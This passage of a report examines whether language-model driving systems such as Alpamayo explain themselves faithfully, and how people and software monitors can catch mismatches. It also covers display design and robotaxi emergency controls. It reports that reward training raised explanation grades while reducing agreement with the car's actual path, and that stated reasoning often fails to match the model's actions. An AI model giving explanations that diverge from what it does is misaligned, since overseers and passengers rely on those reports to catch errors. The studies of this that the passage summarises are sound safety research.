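NVIDIA then trained the model further, using another AI model to grade its explanations. When the training rewarded only good explanations, the grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the match with the path fell to 0.53, making the explanations a worse guide to what the car would do. When the training also rewarded agreement between the explanation and the path, the match rose to 0.85. Text counts as a mismatch if the rules cannot interpret it, so some of the failures may be harmless.

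In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) manually checked 150 explanations that the later Alpamayo 1.5 model gave while driving in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives. They called an explanation reliable if it described the scene accurately, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Fifty failed, 43 of them because they made a claim that the camera images did not support, such as placing a vehicle "directly ahead" when it was in the next lane.

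The explanations were less reliable for changing lanes and yielding, when a passenger might most want them, than for keeping in lane. For keeping in lane, 61 of 75 explanations were reliable, compared with 16 of 42 for changing lanes and 3 of 8 for yielding.

In 26 of the 100 reliable cases, the planned path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. The researchers also judged whether each path was safe, and combining their figures shows how much a bad explanation reveals about bad driving:

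| Explanation | Number of plans | Unsafe plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 50 | 8 |
| Reliable, but the path did not match it | 26 | 7 |
| Reliable and matched by the path | 74 | 2 |

In 15 of the 17 unsafe plans, the explanation had a fault or did not match the path, which is encouraging for the monitoring proposal. But 61 safe plans had the same kinds of problem, so a person who stopped the car whenever one appeared would be wrong about four times out of five. The researchers chose the 150 cases for variety, so these proportions do not describe ordinary traffic, and one person labelled most of the cases. The labellers also had video, a view of the path from above and plenty of time, none of which a passenger has.

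### Whether the text influences the path

A path can match an explanation without depending on it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by changing the text. They took a model's own reasoning, rewrote it to give a different decision, fed it back with the same camera images and measured how far the planned path moved. Rewording alone can also shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

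Effect of meaning = shift after changed reasoning − shift after paraphrased reasoning

In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the decision in the text moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking out the camera images did. The text therefore has some influence on the path, but much less than the images.

The content of the text mattered even less for two other models, AutoVLA and ORION. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path by about 16% of the camera effect on average, while changing its meaning moved it by about 3%.

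AutoVLA's explanations matched its driving well. On one set of test drives, the text described an upcoming move to the left or right in 202 scenes, and the path ended on that side in 187 of them. The text and the path probably agree because the model produces both from the same images.

Alpamayo 1.5 did much worse on the same measure, with 71 matches in 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1 had 59 in 121. Both figures are close to chance, but they may exaggerate the problem because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, apparently without allowing for bends in the road. In one scene from Yu and colleagues, for example, the car correctly nudged left within its lane, but the lane curved right, so the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading. The 26% mismatch that Yu and colleagues found by hand, with the road layout in view, is probably a better guide for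 Alpamayo 1.5, although it covers only reliable explanations.

Other studies disagree about how much the text affects a model's driving. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), researchers inserted contradictory reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the models had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. *VLADriveBench* (2026), as Yu and colleagues summarise it, found that the reasoning shaped Alpamayo 1.5's actions but not ORION's. Differences between models could account for much of the disagreement. Engineers cannot assume that a result for one model holds for another, including Alpamayo 2 Super, which Nvidia has already released as the successor to Alpamayo 1.5.

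The text can be useful for safety monitoring even if it does not cause the path. If the camera misreads a sign as 85, and that error affects both the text and the speed, the text can reveal the fault even if the planner never uses it. Another of Manalu and colleagues' tests gives this idea some support. When they erased objects that the models had named as reasons, the new explanations no longer mentioned those objects. So the text follows the images, at least when an object is gone. The test does not show what happens when the model overlooks an object that is there, and the new path did not always follow the new explanation.

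Explanations can also improve driving without being faithful. In NVIDIA's simulations of 75 difficult scenarios, the model that wrote its reasoning left the road in 11%, compared with 17% for a version that did not. This is a good reason to have the model write its reasoning, but it doesn't show that passengers should believe what it writes.

### Letting software do the checking

If a contradiction is clear enough for a passenger to notice, software could perhaps catch it first. This objection seems largely right for the taped speed sign. Suppose the car stores each road's speed limit in a map. If the camera reads 85 and the map gives 35, the software keeps to the lower figure until it has better evidence, so the car doesn't speed up and the passenger doesn't have to intervene.

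The same check would catch a sign altered to read 45, which few passengers would find odd. It also saves the 4 seconds allowed in the worked example for a person to read the message and respond. Software should therefore handle this case better than a passenger would, even though it is the example most often used to argue for passenger monitoring.

A map check can miss errors. Suppose roadworks have lowered a limit from 50 to 30, the map is out of date, and the camera misreads the temporary sign as 80. If the system uses the lower figure, it will choose 50, which is still 20 too fast. The software might also match the car to the wrong road, such as a motorway instead of the service road beside it. A passenger who saw the temporary sign could catch either error.

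Checking an explanation against a planned path is harder, because the software has to interpret a sentence. Yu and colleagues built several monitors to do this and tested them on the 100 reliable explanations. The simplest used fixed rules to match phrases to manoeuvres. The others asked an AI model to judge whether the path followed the explanation. The best versions also gave the model the path's position relative to the lanes on a detailed map.

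| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with lane positions | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with lane positions | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B with lane positions | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 with lane positions | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

These monitors can find a contradiction before the car acts on it, because they compare the text with a path covering the next 6.4 seconds. A passenger who reads that the car will stop can discover the error only when the car should already be braking.

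But the accurate monitors that the researchers timed were slow. At 50 km/h, a car travels 52 m during a 3.75 s check. Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of writing an answer, was fast enough to check nearly every plan, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 good ones.

Even the lowest false alarm rate would be too high for a display. Alpamayo makes about ten plans a second, so a monitor that checked them all and wrongly flagged 4 in every 74 would raise nearly 2,000 false alarms an hour. The real number could be far lower on routine drives. With Qwen3.5-4B, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches it found from 88% to 60%. The vehicle could respond to a doubtful alarm by planning again or leaving more space, without needing a passenger's attention.

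The monitors also depend on people having already removed the unreliable explanations, which made up a third of the sample. Nobody would remove them in a moving car. Monitors of this type also cannot catch a dangerous path that matches its explanation perfectly. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, five matched their explanations this way.

Checks that do not rely on the explanation can cover some of these cases. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that any guaranteed limits on a driving system's behaviour come mainly from rule-based safeguards outside the driving model. Such a safeguard might reject any path that passes too close to a detected object, whatever reason the model gives. Something must still detect the object, preferably a sensor or program that does not share the driving model's weaknesses.

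*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) lists explanations for users and monitoring with interpretable methods as separate contributions to safety. Developers should keep them separate too, because a vehicle can use a detailed internal explanation to check itself many times a second without showing any of it to the people inside.

### What is left for the person

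People are most useful when they know something the software cannot check. A passenger knows the destination and may also know that the bridge ahead is closed or that the road floods after rain. They can also understand a police officer's gestures or a builder's shout, which the car may misinterpret. To help people catch these errors, the best explanation is usually an early, simple statement of the car's plan, such as the next turn or the road it is about to enter. A read-out or ready-made sentence can provide this without using a language model to guess the reason.

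The software may also detect a conflict it cannot resolve, such as a temporary sign showing a different speed limit from the map. It could slow the car and show both limits to a supervising owner, who is already responsible for the speed and can look at the sign, so the failure would no longer be silent. A passenger could also say which limit is right, but the car should remain safe if they don't respond.

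Test drivers can use explanations that are too unreliable for anyone else. If the explanation is that the car will yield, but the car keeps its speed, the test driver should brake first and report the mismatch afterwards. Even when the driving was safe, the report may help engineers find a fault in the model. The same mismatch would either frighten a passenger needlessly or warn them too late.

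## Choosing what the display says, when and through which channel

An accurate explanation does not help if it comes too late, leaves out the part that is wrong, or appears on a screen nobody is looking at. Designers therefore have to choose what to show, in how much detail, when, how often and through which channel. Researchers comparing designs have mostly measured liking and trust, and sometimes driving, but hardly ever whether people caught a dangerous error. Some results count against the designs riders preferred.

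### Actions, reasons and plans

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested whether a car should tell its driver what it is doing, why, or both. Sixty-four students drove a 12 km course in a simulator built from part of a Ford Mustang. They did the driving themselves, but the car braked automatically when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. One group heard no message. The other three each heard one of these, about a second before the braking:

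- "Car is braking"
- "Obstacle ahead"
- "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"

Drivers who heard only the action drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues think that "Car is braking" suggested to drivers that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. Drivers who heard the full message drove most safely but were also in the worst mood, perhaps because they had too much to take in at once.

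The road-edge result was the only significant one among six measures, which included collisions and missed stop signs, so it may be partly due to chance. The car also always braked for a good reason, so the experiment measured how well people did their own share of the driving and didn't test whether they would notice the car making a mistake.

The reason and the action in a message are both useful for monitoring. The reason can reveal that the car has misread a speed limit, and the person can check the stated action against what the car does. If the car fails to brake, "Obstacle ahead" remains true and may even reassure the driver, but "Braking for obstacle" proves false within a second or two. The second message is also only three words long, compared with seven for the combined message that the students disliked.

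A message can also include what will happen next. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Zhou, 2022) tested explanations based on the three levels of situation awareness. Participants were more satisfied with a screen alone for messages about what was there or what it meant, and with a screen and voice together for predictions. Adding voice to predictions suits monitoring quite well, because people may be looking away from the screen when they need to know the vehicle's plan.

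Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, compared two displays in a laboratory and on real roads. The perception display showed the objects the car had detected, and the attention display resembled a saliency map. Passengers rated their trust, safety and situation awareness higher when they could see what the car perceived, even without being given a reason for its actions. On the road, an experimenter played the part of the automated system. This is a safe way to try out a display, but without the real system's faults, it cannot test whether the display would reveal them.

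### How much to show at once

Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, began with a workshop in which people designed their own displays. The participants came up with one as plain as a satnav and another that showed everything the car was processing and what it would do next.

The researchers then showed each of 206 licensed drivers one of these in an online study, with computer-generated still images and a short narration. In the highway scenario, another car cut in dangerously. In the suburban scenario, the car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason, and then a school came into view from behind some trees. At each of three scenes, participants chose what they would do, from letting the car carry on to taking over.

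The amount of information made no significant difference in either scenario. The scenario itself mattered much more. When the other car cut in, 76 of the 206 people chose to take over, compared with only 24 when their own car slowed down near the school (counts calculated from the published percentages).

In the highway results, 33.3% of people who had already been alert chose to take over when the car cut in if they had the full display, compared with 51.5% if they had the plain one. Among people who had been more relaxed, the figures were 34.3% and 19.7%. The full display may have reassured the alert people and made the relaxed ones more watchful, which would be useful in a monitoring system. But the overall comparison was not significant, so the pattern may be noise. Participants also responded by choosing an answer beside a still image, which is very different from taking the wheel.

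In the suburban scenario, the vehicle behaved oddly but was not malfunctioning. A message such as "School ahead, slowing to 20" could have kept some of those 24 people from taking over needlessly.

### Detail that exposes errors

Explanations detailed enough to show what the car has misunderstood may also frighten the people who read or hear them. *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a virtual-reality simulator with 39 people, 28 of whom had a driving licence. Each took three rides of about four to five minutes as a passenger in a Level 4 car that gave spoken explanations.

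On one ride, the messages were vague. They used "road users" for pedestrians, "vehicle" for everything else that moved, and "traffic signs" for traffic lights, without mentioning the lights' colour. The other two rides had detailed messages, such as "Stopping because traffic light is red on my lane". On one of these, 1 of 22 messages was wrong, calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong, including some that confused a pedestrian with a cyclist or described a green light as switched off.

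Participants could not take over driving, but they could press a button whenever the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. The ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Vague messages | Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
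| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People felt about as safe and calm with detailed messages as with vague ones when nearly all the detailed messages were correct. When half were wrong, people felt less safe and more anxious, and pressed the button three times as often. The researchers had worded the vague messages to conceal the car's errors. One participant was less anxious on the vague ride because the car seemed to understand its surroundings better, though it did not. In someone monitoring the car, this kind of comfort is a form of overreliance.

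The wish to take over is harder to interpret. An earlier paper, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), compared only the first two columns. It found that passengers had a significantly stronger wish to take over with detailed messages, although only one of those messages was wrong. In the later analysis of all three rides, the wish was significantly stronger with the half-wrong messages than with the vague ones, but the two detailed rides did not differ significantly. Both papers report the same 39 people and the same averages, so they amount to one experiment.

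The findings do not conflict if errors raise anxiety while detail by itself raises the wish to take over. The 2023 paper suggests that detail has this effect because it lets passengers follow the car's reasoning and compare it with what they would have done. One participant wanted to take over because some decisions and explanations did not match their own way of driving. Having a licence made no significant difference. Passengers may therefore want control because the car is wrong or merely because it drives differently from them, and a designer cannot tell which from the wish alone.

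The reaction was also rather mild, as the average wish to take over stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale, even when half the messages were wrong. That ride had 11 more wrong messages than the mostly correct one but only about 3.3 more button presses, or roughly one extra press for every three or four extra errors. Some people probably noticed the errors but weren't troubled by them, because the car was driving well.

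### When the wish to take over helps

Omeiza and colleagues made sure that none of the errors affected the driving. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride, so stopping it would have meant stopping a car that was working properly.

In a real malfunction, the same unease might make a passenger look up in time. One participant on the half-wrong ride wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to check that the car was making the right decisions. This made the ride worse, but it meant the participant was monitoring the car, at least for a few minutes.

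Whether acting on such a suspicion is worthwhile depends on how often it is right and how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the car really is about to do something dangerous, H the harm that intervening would prevent, and C the harm that a needless intervention would cause. Intervening reduces the expected harm if:

pH > (1 − p)C

Let p be the probability that a plan is unsafe when its explanation is faulty or mismatched. On the simulated rides, p was zero. Among the Alpamayo plans that Yu and colleagues checked by hand, it was about 0.2. If p is 0.2, intervening is worthwhile only when the harm it would prevent is more than four times the harm of a needless intervention.

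Even a slight suspicion is useful to a test driver or a supervising owner, because they can respond by moving a foot over the brake, which has almost no downside. If a passenger's only control is a button that stops the car, acting on a suspicion in fast traffic could cause a crash, so anxiety they can't safely act on is mostly just unpleasant.

These differences suggest that the message should give just enough detail to distinguish between situations in which the car ought to behave differently. "Traffic sign" is too vague because a car should stop at a red light and go at a green one. The difference between a car and a van ahead seldom matters, so "vehicle ahead" is usually enough. A bicycle and a motorcycle may look alike to the software but can move very differently, so naming the right one is sometimes worth the extra detail.

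Following this rule would hide many harmless errors from passengers without hiding the dangerous ones. Test drivers are an exception because their work includes reporting faults, and a car that keeps mistaking vans for buses may have a fault that matters in other situations. They can see the finer labels on a separate screen or check them in a log after the drive.

### Telling people before the car acts

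People generally prefer to hear about an action in advance. In a study by Haspiel and colleagues, cited by Atakishiyev and colleagues, drivers preferred explanations just before the car acted to explanations afterwards. A participant in the vague condition of the Omeiza experiment wanted the message a few metres before the car stopped, to know that it was going to stop.

A few metres' warning may be enough for comfort but not for monitoring. The drivers in Koo's study had about one second between the message and the braking. Someone who needs 4 s to respond, as assumed in the speed-sign example, would respond 3 s after the braking began. If the car was braking at 3 m/s² from 50 km/h for an obstacle that did not exist, it would have slowed to about 18 km/h by then, and a driver behind might already have hit it.

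The car can't give early notice of how it will respond to something that suddenly appears in the road. But it usually plans lane changes, turns and stops at junctions several seconds ahead, so the message should come early enough for a person to take it in, check it against the road and cancel the manoeuvre. At 50 km/h, 4 s of notice means showing the message 56 m before the manoeuvre starts.

But a message can also come too early. Driving software may revise its plan several times a second, and a display that showed every revision would flicker between "Moving left" and "Staying in lane". The software could wait until a plan has lasted, say, half a second before displaying it. This delay leaves the person less time to respond, so it should be shorter for fast manoeuvres. If the car drops a plan it has announced, the display needs to show that too, or the person may mistake the change for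 a malfunction.

### How often to interrupt

Someone who hears explanations all the time may stop listening. The detailed ride with one error had 22 spoken messages in 256 seconds, or one about every 12 seconds. At that rate, an hour-long ride would have more than 300 messages, and if each lasted two or three seconds, they would take up about a fifth of the journey. Only a few participants complained of repetition on these short rides, but a daily commuter might well be less patient.

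Atakishiyev and colleagues, drawing on Koo's work, suggest alerting drivers when the system starts to carry out a decision or requests a takeover, when driving conditions change substantially, and when a sensor fails. They also report that passengers in Kim and colleagues' road study preferred to receive explanations in critical and risky traffic rather than continuously.

Participants in *To Explain or Not to Explain* rated how necessary an explanation was in various driving situations. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that participants tended to want explanations in near-crashes and emergencies and cared less about having them during ordinary driving.

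This preference makes sense for passengers who want reassurance, but it creates a serious problem for monitoring. A display that appears only in risky situations relies on the software to detect the risk, which it may not do in a silent failure. For example, a car that has misread a 35 mph sign as 85 on an empty road might estimate the risk as low, so its screen would stay blank when it could have exposed the error.

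A better solution is to keep a small amount of information on the screen throughout the drive, such as the speed limit the car is using and its next manoeuvre, and save sound for changes. The speed limit can stay in view without interrupting anyone, and a short tone can draw attention to it if it jumps from 35 to 85. To sound the tone, the software only has to detect a large change, not determine that 85 is wrong.

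If the tone sounded at every change of speed limit, people would soon learn to ignore it on a drive through several villages. A designer could reserve it for rises of more than 20 mph, but then it would not sound if the car misread a sign as 45 mph. A supervising owner may accept more tones than a passenger would, because the owner is responsible for the car's speed.

### Screen, windshield, voice, light and vibration

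Passengers may be reading or asleep, so a screen is of little use unless something else gets their attention. In the takeover experiments, people responded faster to sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone. But a live explanation differs from a takeover request because the person has to understand it before deciding whether to act.

*Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (Avgousti, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared voice and text. Thirty-six people wearing virtual-reality headsets rode in a simulated self-driving car. Half heard messages such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead", and the other half read them at the top of the view.

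Average trust was 0.25 points higher with voice, on a scale from 1 to 7. The voice group also pressed the car's control buttons an average of 1.06 more times, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in presses ran from about 2 fewer to 4 more. Participants averaged only about seven presses each, so the experiment can't rule out that voice makes people intervene much more often.

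The same study tested optional control with two buttons. One made the car more cautious for a few seconds, and the other overrode its decision to stop or keep going. Everyone rode first without buttons or explanations, then with buttons only, and finally with both. Thirty-two of the 36 participants found the last ride the most comfortable, but they had also had the most practice by then, so the order of the rides may explain part of the preference. Twelve preferred riding with neither buttons nor explanations to riding with buttons alone.

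Avgousti was interested in unnecessary interventions, and so treated fewer button presses as a good result. But the simulated car ignored traffic lights and speed limit signs, so some participants may have had good reason to press. For monitoring, a count of presses means little unless the researcher knows what, if anything, the car was doing wrong at the time.

Schneider, Ghellal and colleagues (2021) had 22 people take virtual-reality shuttle rides with feedback through light, sound, pictures, text or vibration, one channel at a time. Riders had a more positive experience with light or pictures than without feedback. The researchers did not test which channel helps people find faults.

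Displays on the windshield can mark a pedestrian or a lane in its actual position, so a driver does not have to match a small picture to the road. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a review by Kettle and Lee, who found that such displays can improve trust, acceptance and driving safety. Kettle and Lee also called for research on the displays' effects over the long term and in poor visibility. When a driver is monitoring the car, however, bright outlines around detected objects may draw the driver's eyes away from an object the car has missed.

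The following table shows which information suits each channel. It is based partly on these experiments and partly on the physical limits of each channel.

| Channel | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Speed limit, planned path, next manoeuvre | Reaches only someone who looks at it, and takes a driver's eyes off the road |
| Windshield | The place where the car will stop or merge | Can clutter the view or hide an object |
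| Voice | A change of plan and its reason | Takes seconds to hear and soon becomes tiresome |
| Light | The side or direction to look | Cannot give a reason |
| Vibration | Getting someone's attention | Cannot give a reason, and works only through something the person is touching |

A sensible combination for a supervising owner is a constant display close to the line of sight and a sound when the plan changes in an important way. Passengers need the sound more, because they have no duty to look at anything, but they should hear it less often. Some people cannot hear the voice or see the screen, so designers should convey every essential part of the message through more than one channel.

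### Showing how certain the system is

A display can also show how certain the system is about what it has detected or about whether it can cope. In a 2013 simulator study cited by Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, Helldin and colleagues showed some drivers how uncertain the automation was. These drivers took over faster when needed and trusted the system less than the others, but also spent more time looking away from the road. They seem to have used the display to judge when they could safely do something else.

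Displaying the system's certainty is useful at Level 3, where drivers may look away. At Level 2 it could be dangerous, because a supervising owner who sees high certainty might take it as permission to check their phone.

Omeiza and colleagues summarise two studies in which Kunze and colleagues tested ways of showing uncertainty. The first used an animated heartbeat with several levels on a screen, which helped people match their trust to the system's abilities and improved their situation awareness. However, drivers then have to watch both the instruments and the road. The second study used a peripheral display, which people can notice without looking straight at it. This reduced their workload and improved their takeovers. A peripheral display seems better for uncertainty that changes gradually, because a person needs only a rough idea of the level until it rises.

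The usefulness of an uncertainty display depends on how accurately the system estimates its own reliability. If the estimate is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the readings marked as 90% certain are right. The rest are silent failures, because they are wrong but the display shows them as confident. The camera's reading of 85 on the taped sign might have been assigned high confidence too.

Suppose a car reads 1,000 speed signs and misreads 10 of them. The display flags the 50 least certain readings, which include 6 of the errors. A driver who checks every flag will catch those 6 errors but also check 44 correct readings. The other 4 errors appear without a flag, and the driver may be less likely to question them than if the display never showed uncertainty. Flagging more readings would catch more errors but take up more of the driver's attention.

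Drivers also can't tell from a percentage what to do. A driver who sees "Certainty 62%" doesn't know what the car is unsure about or whether 62% is bad, but one who sees "Can't read speed sign" knows where to look and what to check. With passengers, the car should usually handle uncertainty by slowing down or leaving more space, and show them a message only if they can help or would otherwise wonder why it had slowed.

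### A car slowing for a closed lane

Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane of a road with two lanes in its direction. A sign warns that the right lane closes in 400 m. The car reads the sign and plans to slow down and merge into the left lane behind a white van. The table gives a poor and a better message for the backup driver and for the passenger.

| Person | Poor message | Better message |
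|---|---|---|
| Backup driver | "Adjusting speed for conditions ahead", on the centre screen once the car starts to brake | "Right lane closed. Merging left behind white van", spoken as soon as the plan is stable, with the planned path shown near the driver's line of sight |
| Passenger | "Obstacle detected. Lane-change certainty 62%", with an alarm sound | "Right lane closed ahead. Slowing down and moving left", with a soft tone, on screen until the car has changed lanes |

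The poor message for the backup driver would be true of almost any slowdown, so it gives them nothing to check. It also comes late and draws their eyes down to the centre of the car just before a lane change. A full list of the cones, workers and signs the car has detected would be no better, because hearing it could take ten seconds.

With the better message, the driver can check that the lane is closed, find the van and look for a motorcycle in the gap behind it. If the car starts to change lanes before the van has passed, the driver knows at once that the car is not following its stated plan and can hold it in its lane. A test driver might also want to know how certain the system was about the gap, but can look that up afterwards.

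The poor message for the passenger is alarming and doesn't explain what the car will do. The better one leaves out the van, because a passenger may not be able to see it and cannot steer around it. It still includes the car's plan, so the passenger can tell that something is wrong if the car keeps its speed and carries on towards the cones.

The passenger can act on this only if the message comes early. A button that brakes the car at 2 m/s² needs 123 m to stop it from 80 km/h, and the car covers another 89 m in the 4 s the passenger needs to take in the message and respond. If the message appears 400 m before the closure, the passenger has about 8 s to see whether the car slows down. At 250 m, less than 2 s remain. A backup driver who needs 2.5 s to respond and can brake at 7 m/s² has nearly 14 s to spare if the message appears at 400 m.

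If the car fails to read the sign at all, neither of the better messages will appear. The constant part of the display will show "Staying in right lane", and a backup driver who has seen the sign could spot the conflict immediately. A passenger reading a book will hear nothing, because the car's plan has not changed.

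## Designing the emergency controls

A passenger who sees the car carrying on towards the cones has to press a button, and what that button does varies a lot between vehicles. In the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, the button marked "Stop" makes the car look for a place to pull over. In the robotaxis of Amazon-owned Zoox, the emergency button starts a call to the support team. Unlike the button in the speed-sign story, neither of these simply puts on the brakes.

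The table compares what happens after someone activates each of five kinds of control. The times are rough estimates that assume the vehicle responds as designed.

| Control | Who can use it | How fast it acts | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel and pedals | Test drivers and supervising owners | At once, as gently or as hard as the person chooses | The person may brake or swerve needlessly, and a wheel that the software turns can injure a hand |
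| Immediate stop in the lane | Attendants, and passengers in some vehicles | Braking starts within about a second | It can throw people forward and leaves an obstacle in traffic |
| Pull over at a safe place | Passengers | Several seconds in town, possibly minutes on a motorway | The software that may be at fault keeps driving in the meantime |
| Call to remote support | Passengers | Tens of seconds at best | The vehicle may carry on while the passenger waits |
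| Opening the door | Anyone inside | At once in a stationary vehicle | The person may step or fall into traffic |

### What Waymo, Zoox and Tesla give their riders

Waymo's *In-car features*, Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describe the controls available to riders.

| | Waymo | Zoox robotaxi | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the ride early | "Pull over" in the app or on the screen | "Pull Over" on the screen, which support staff then confirm by voice | "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app |
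| Getting help | "Support" on the screen or in the app | Overhead emergency button, screen, app or phone | "Support" on the screen, or the overhead "Stop" button, which also starts a pull-over |
| Stopping in the lane | No rider control listed | No rider control listed | Pulling the door lever fully up |
| Wheel and pedals | Present but off-limits | None | None |

Waymo's riders may have to search for the control. One version of Waymo's *In-car features* places it under cabin preferences on the in-car screen, along with the temperature and legroom, while another places it directly on the passenger screen. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, from September 2026, advises riders who can't find the option to look in the cabin preferences. Having to search is tolerable for someone who wants to get out at a bakery, but not for someone who thinks the car has misread a junction. Riders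 can cancel the request, though, so pressing the control by mistake does little harm.

At Zoox, a support team member speaks to the riders to confirm that they want to pull over. If that takes 15 s, a robotaxi travelling at 40 km/h covers 167 m before it starts looking for a place to stop. Zoox also warns that a call may take a moment to connect.

A light pull on the Cybercab's door lever opens the door at the end of a ride but doesn't stop a moving car. A full pull releases the door mechanically and makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can, or possibly pull over if it is travelling fast. A rider who wants the quickest stop therefore has to unlatch a door while the car is moving, which seems a poor trade-off. Tesla reserves the full pull for imminent danger or for a car that has ignored a request to pull over.

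Tesla's other robotaxi, a converted Model Y, leaves autonomous mode and parks if a passenger's seat belt comes undone or a door stays open, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026). Tesla gives this as advice on keeping a stopped vehicle still, so it may not apply at speed.

Touching the wheel of a Waymo or sitting in the driver's seat also ends the ride, according to PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber*. Passengers shouldn't rely on this as an emergency brake, because they can't know where or how abruptly the car will stop.

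### When stopping is not enough

On 8 November 2017, a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas stopped for a reversing truck, but the truck still hit it. The US transport accident investigator's report, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (NTSB, 2019), reconstructs the event from video, vehicle data and interviews.

The shuttle, made by the French company Navya, had no steering wheel or pedals. It was carrying seven passengers and an attendant when the truck ahead began backing into an alley. The shuttle slowed by itself. When it was about 3 m from the truck and moving at less than 1 mph, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button on the wall. The button cut the motor, applied three types of brakes and turned on the hazard lights. The truck kept reversing and struck the shuttle 11 s after the shuttle had stopped. Nobody was hurt.

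The attendant had seen the danger and had more time to respond than most malfunctions allow, but the button could only stop the shuttle, which had almost stopped already. He needed a horn or a way to move the shuttle, and both were on a hand-held controller stored in a closed compartment. He waved at the truck driver and hit the window with his palm.

The NTSB attributed the collision to the truck driver, who had expected the shuttle to leave him enough room, and said a contributing factor was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. Keolis, the shuttle's operator, had told US regulators that trained drivers would be placed where they could take control. But the attendant told investigators that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which matched Keolis's policy. After the crash, Keolis had attendants take out the controller at the start of every trip and keep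 it available.

Sounding a horn might not have saved the shuttle, but it would have taken about a second. Passengers in a stopped Cybercab could face the same problem. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* describes on-screen driving controls that include a horn button, but only first responders can access them, by showing a badge to Tesla's support team. Letting passengers sound the horn when the car is stationary would lead to some pranks, but it would also let them warn a driver who is reversing into them, at far less risk than opening a door.

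### Braking that injures people

Sudden stops can hurt people even at walking or jogging speed. In February 2020, a shuttle made by the French company EasyMile braked abruptly at about 7 mph in Columbus, Ohio, and a seated passenger fell to the floor and was injured. A passenger who keeps moving at 7 mph when the vehicle stops hits the floor or the opposite seat about as fast as if they had fallen half a metre. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, suspended passenger service on EasyMile's shuttles nationwide, and the company's remedies included seat belts.

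The braking in Columbus happened without anyone pressing a button, but a button that triggers the same braking would endanger the same people, including those who had no say in pressing it. Navya's shuttle, for example, had room for four standing passengers.

Hard braking and swerving have also injured test drivers, even though they sit belted behind a wheel. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* cites US workplace-safety data, obtained by TechCrunch, that list at least 24 such injuries at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. One test driver was injured and missed 175 days of work after a Waymo detected children in its path and braked hard, although the stop may well have been justified.

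In another case, a Waymo unexpectedly reversed, and the spinning steering wheel caught the test driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Keeping hands on the wheel helps drivers prepare for a swerve, but it can also injure them. Test drivers should learn a grip that lets the wheel turn without trapping a thumb or wrist.

Zoox employees told TechCrunch that the company's test vehicles were still braking too hard in July 2026, and one said that the whole system sometimes shuts down and brakes abruptly even at high speed. These accounts show that the injuries happen, but their rate can't be calculated without the hours or miles driven. The data also cover only some workplace injuries, as Engadget notes, and they don't show how often passengers are hurt, because passengers are not employees.

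How hard the vehicle should brake when a passenger presses the stop button depends partly on the driver behind. Suppose that driver is travelling at 50 km/h, 1.5 s behind the vehicle, and can brake at 7 m/s².

| Braking after the press | Time taken off the passenger's time budget | Time the driver behind has to react |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
| 4 m/s² | 1.7 s | 2.2 s |
| 2 m/s² | 3.5 s | 3.9 s |

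Gentle braking leaves the passenger with 2.5 s less and the driver behind with nearly 2.5 s more. Passengers will often press the button when they only suspect a hazard, so the gentler settings seem the better default. A separate collision-avoidance system can still brake harder if something is in the way.

### Who decides when the car stops

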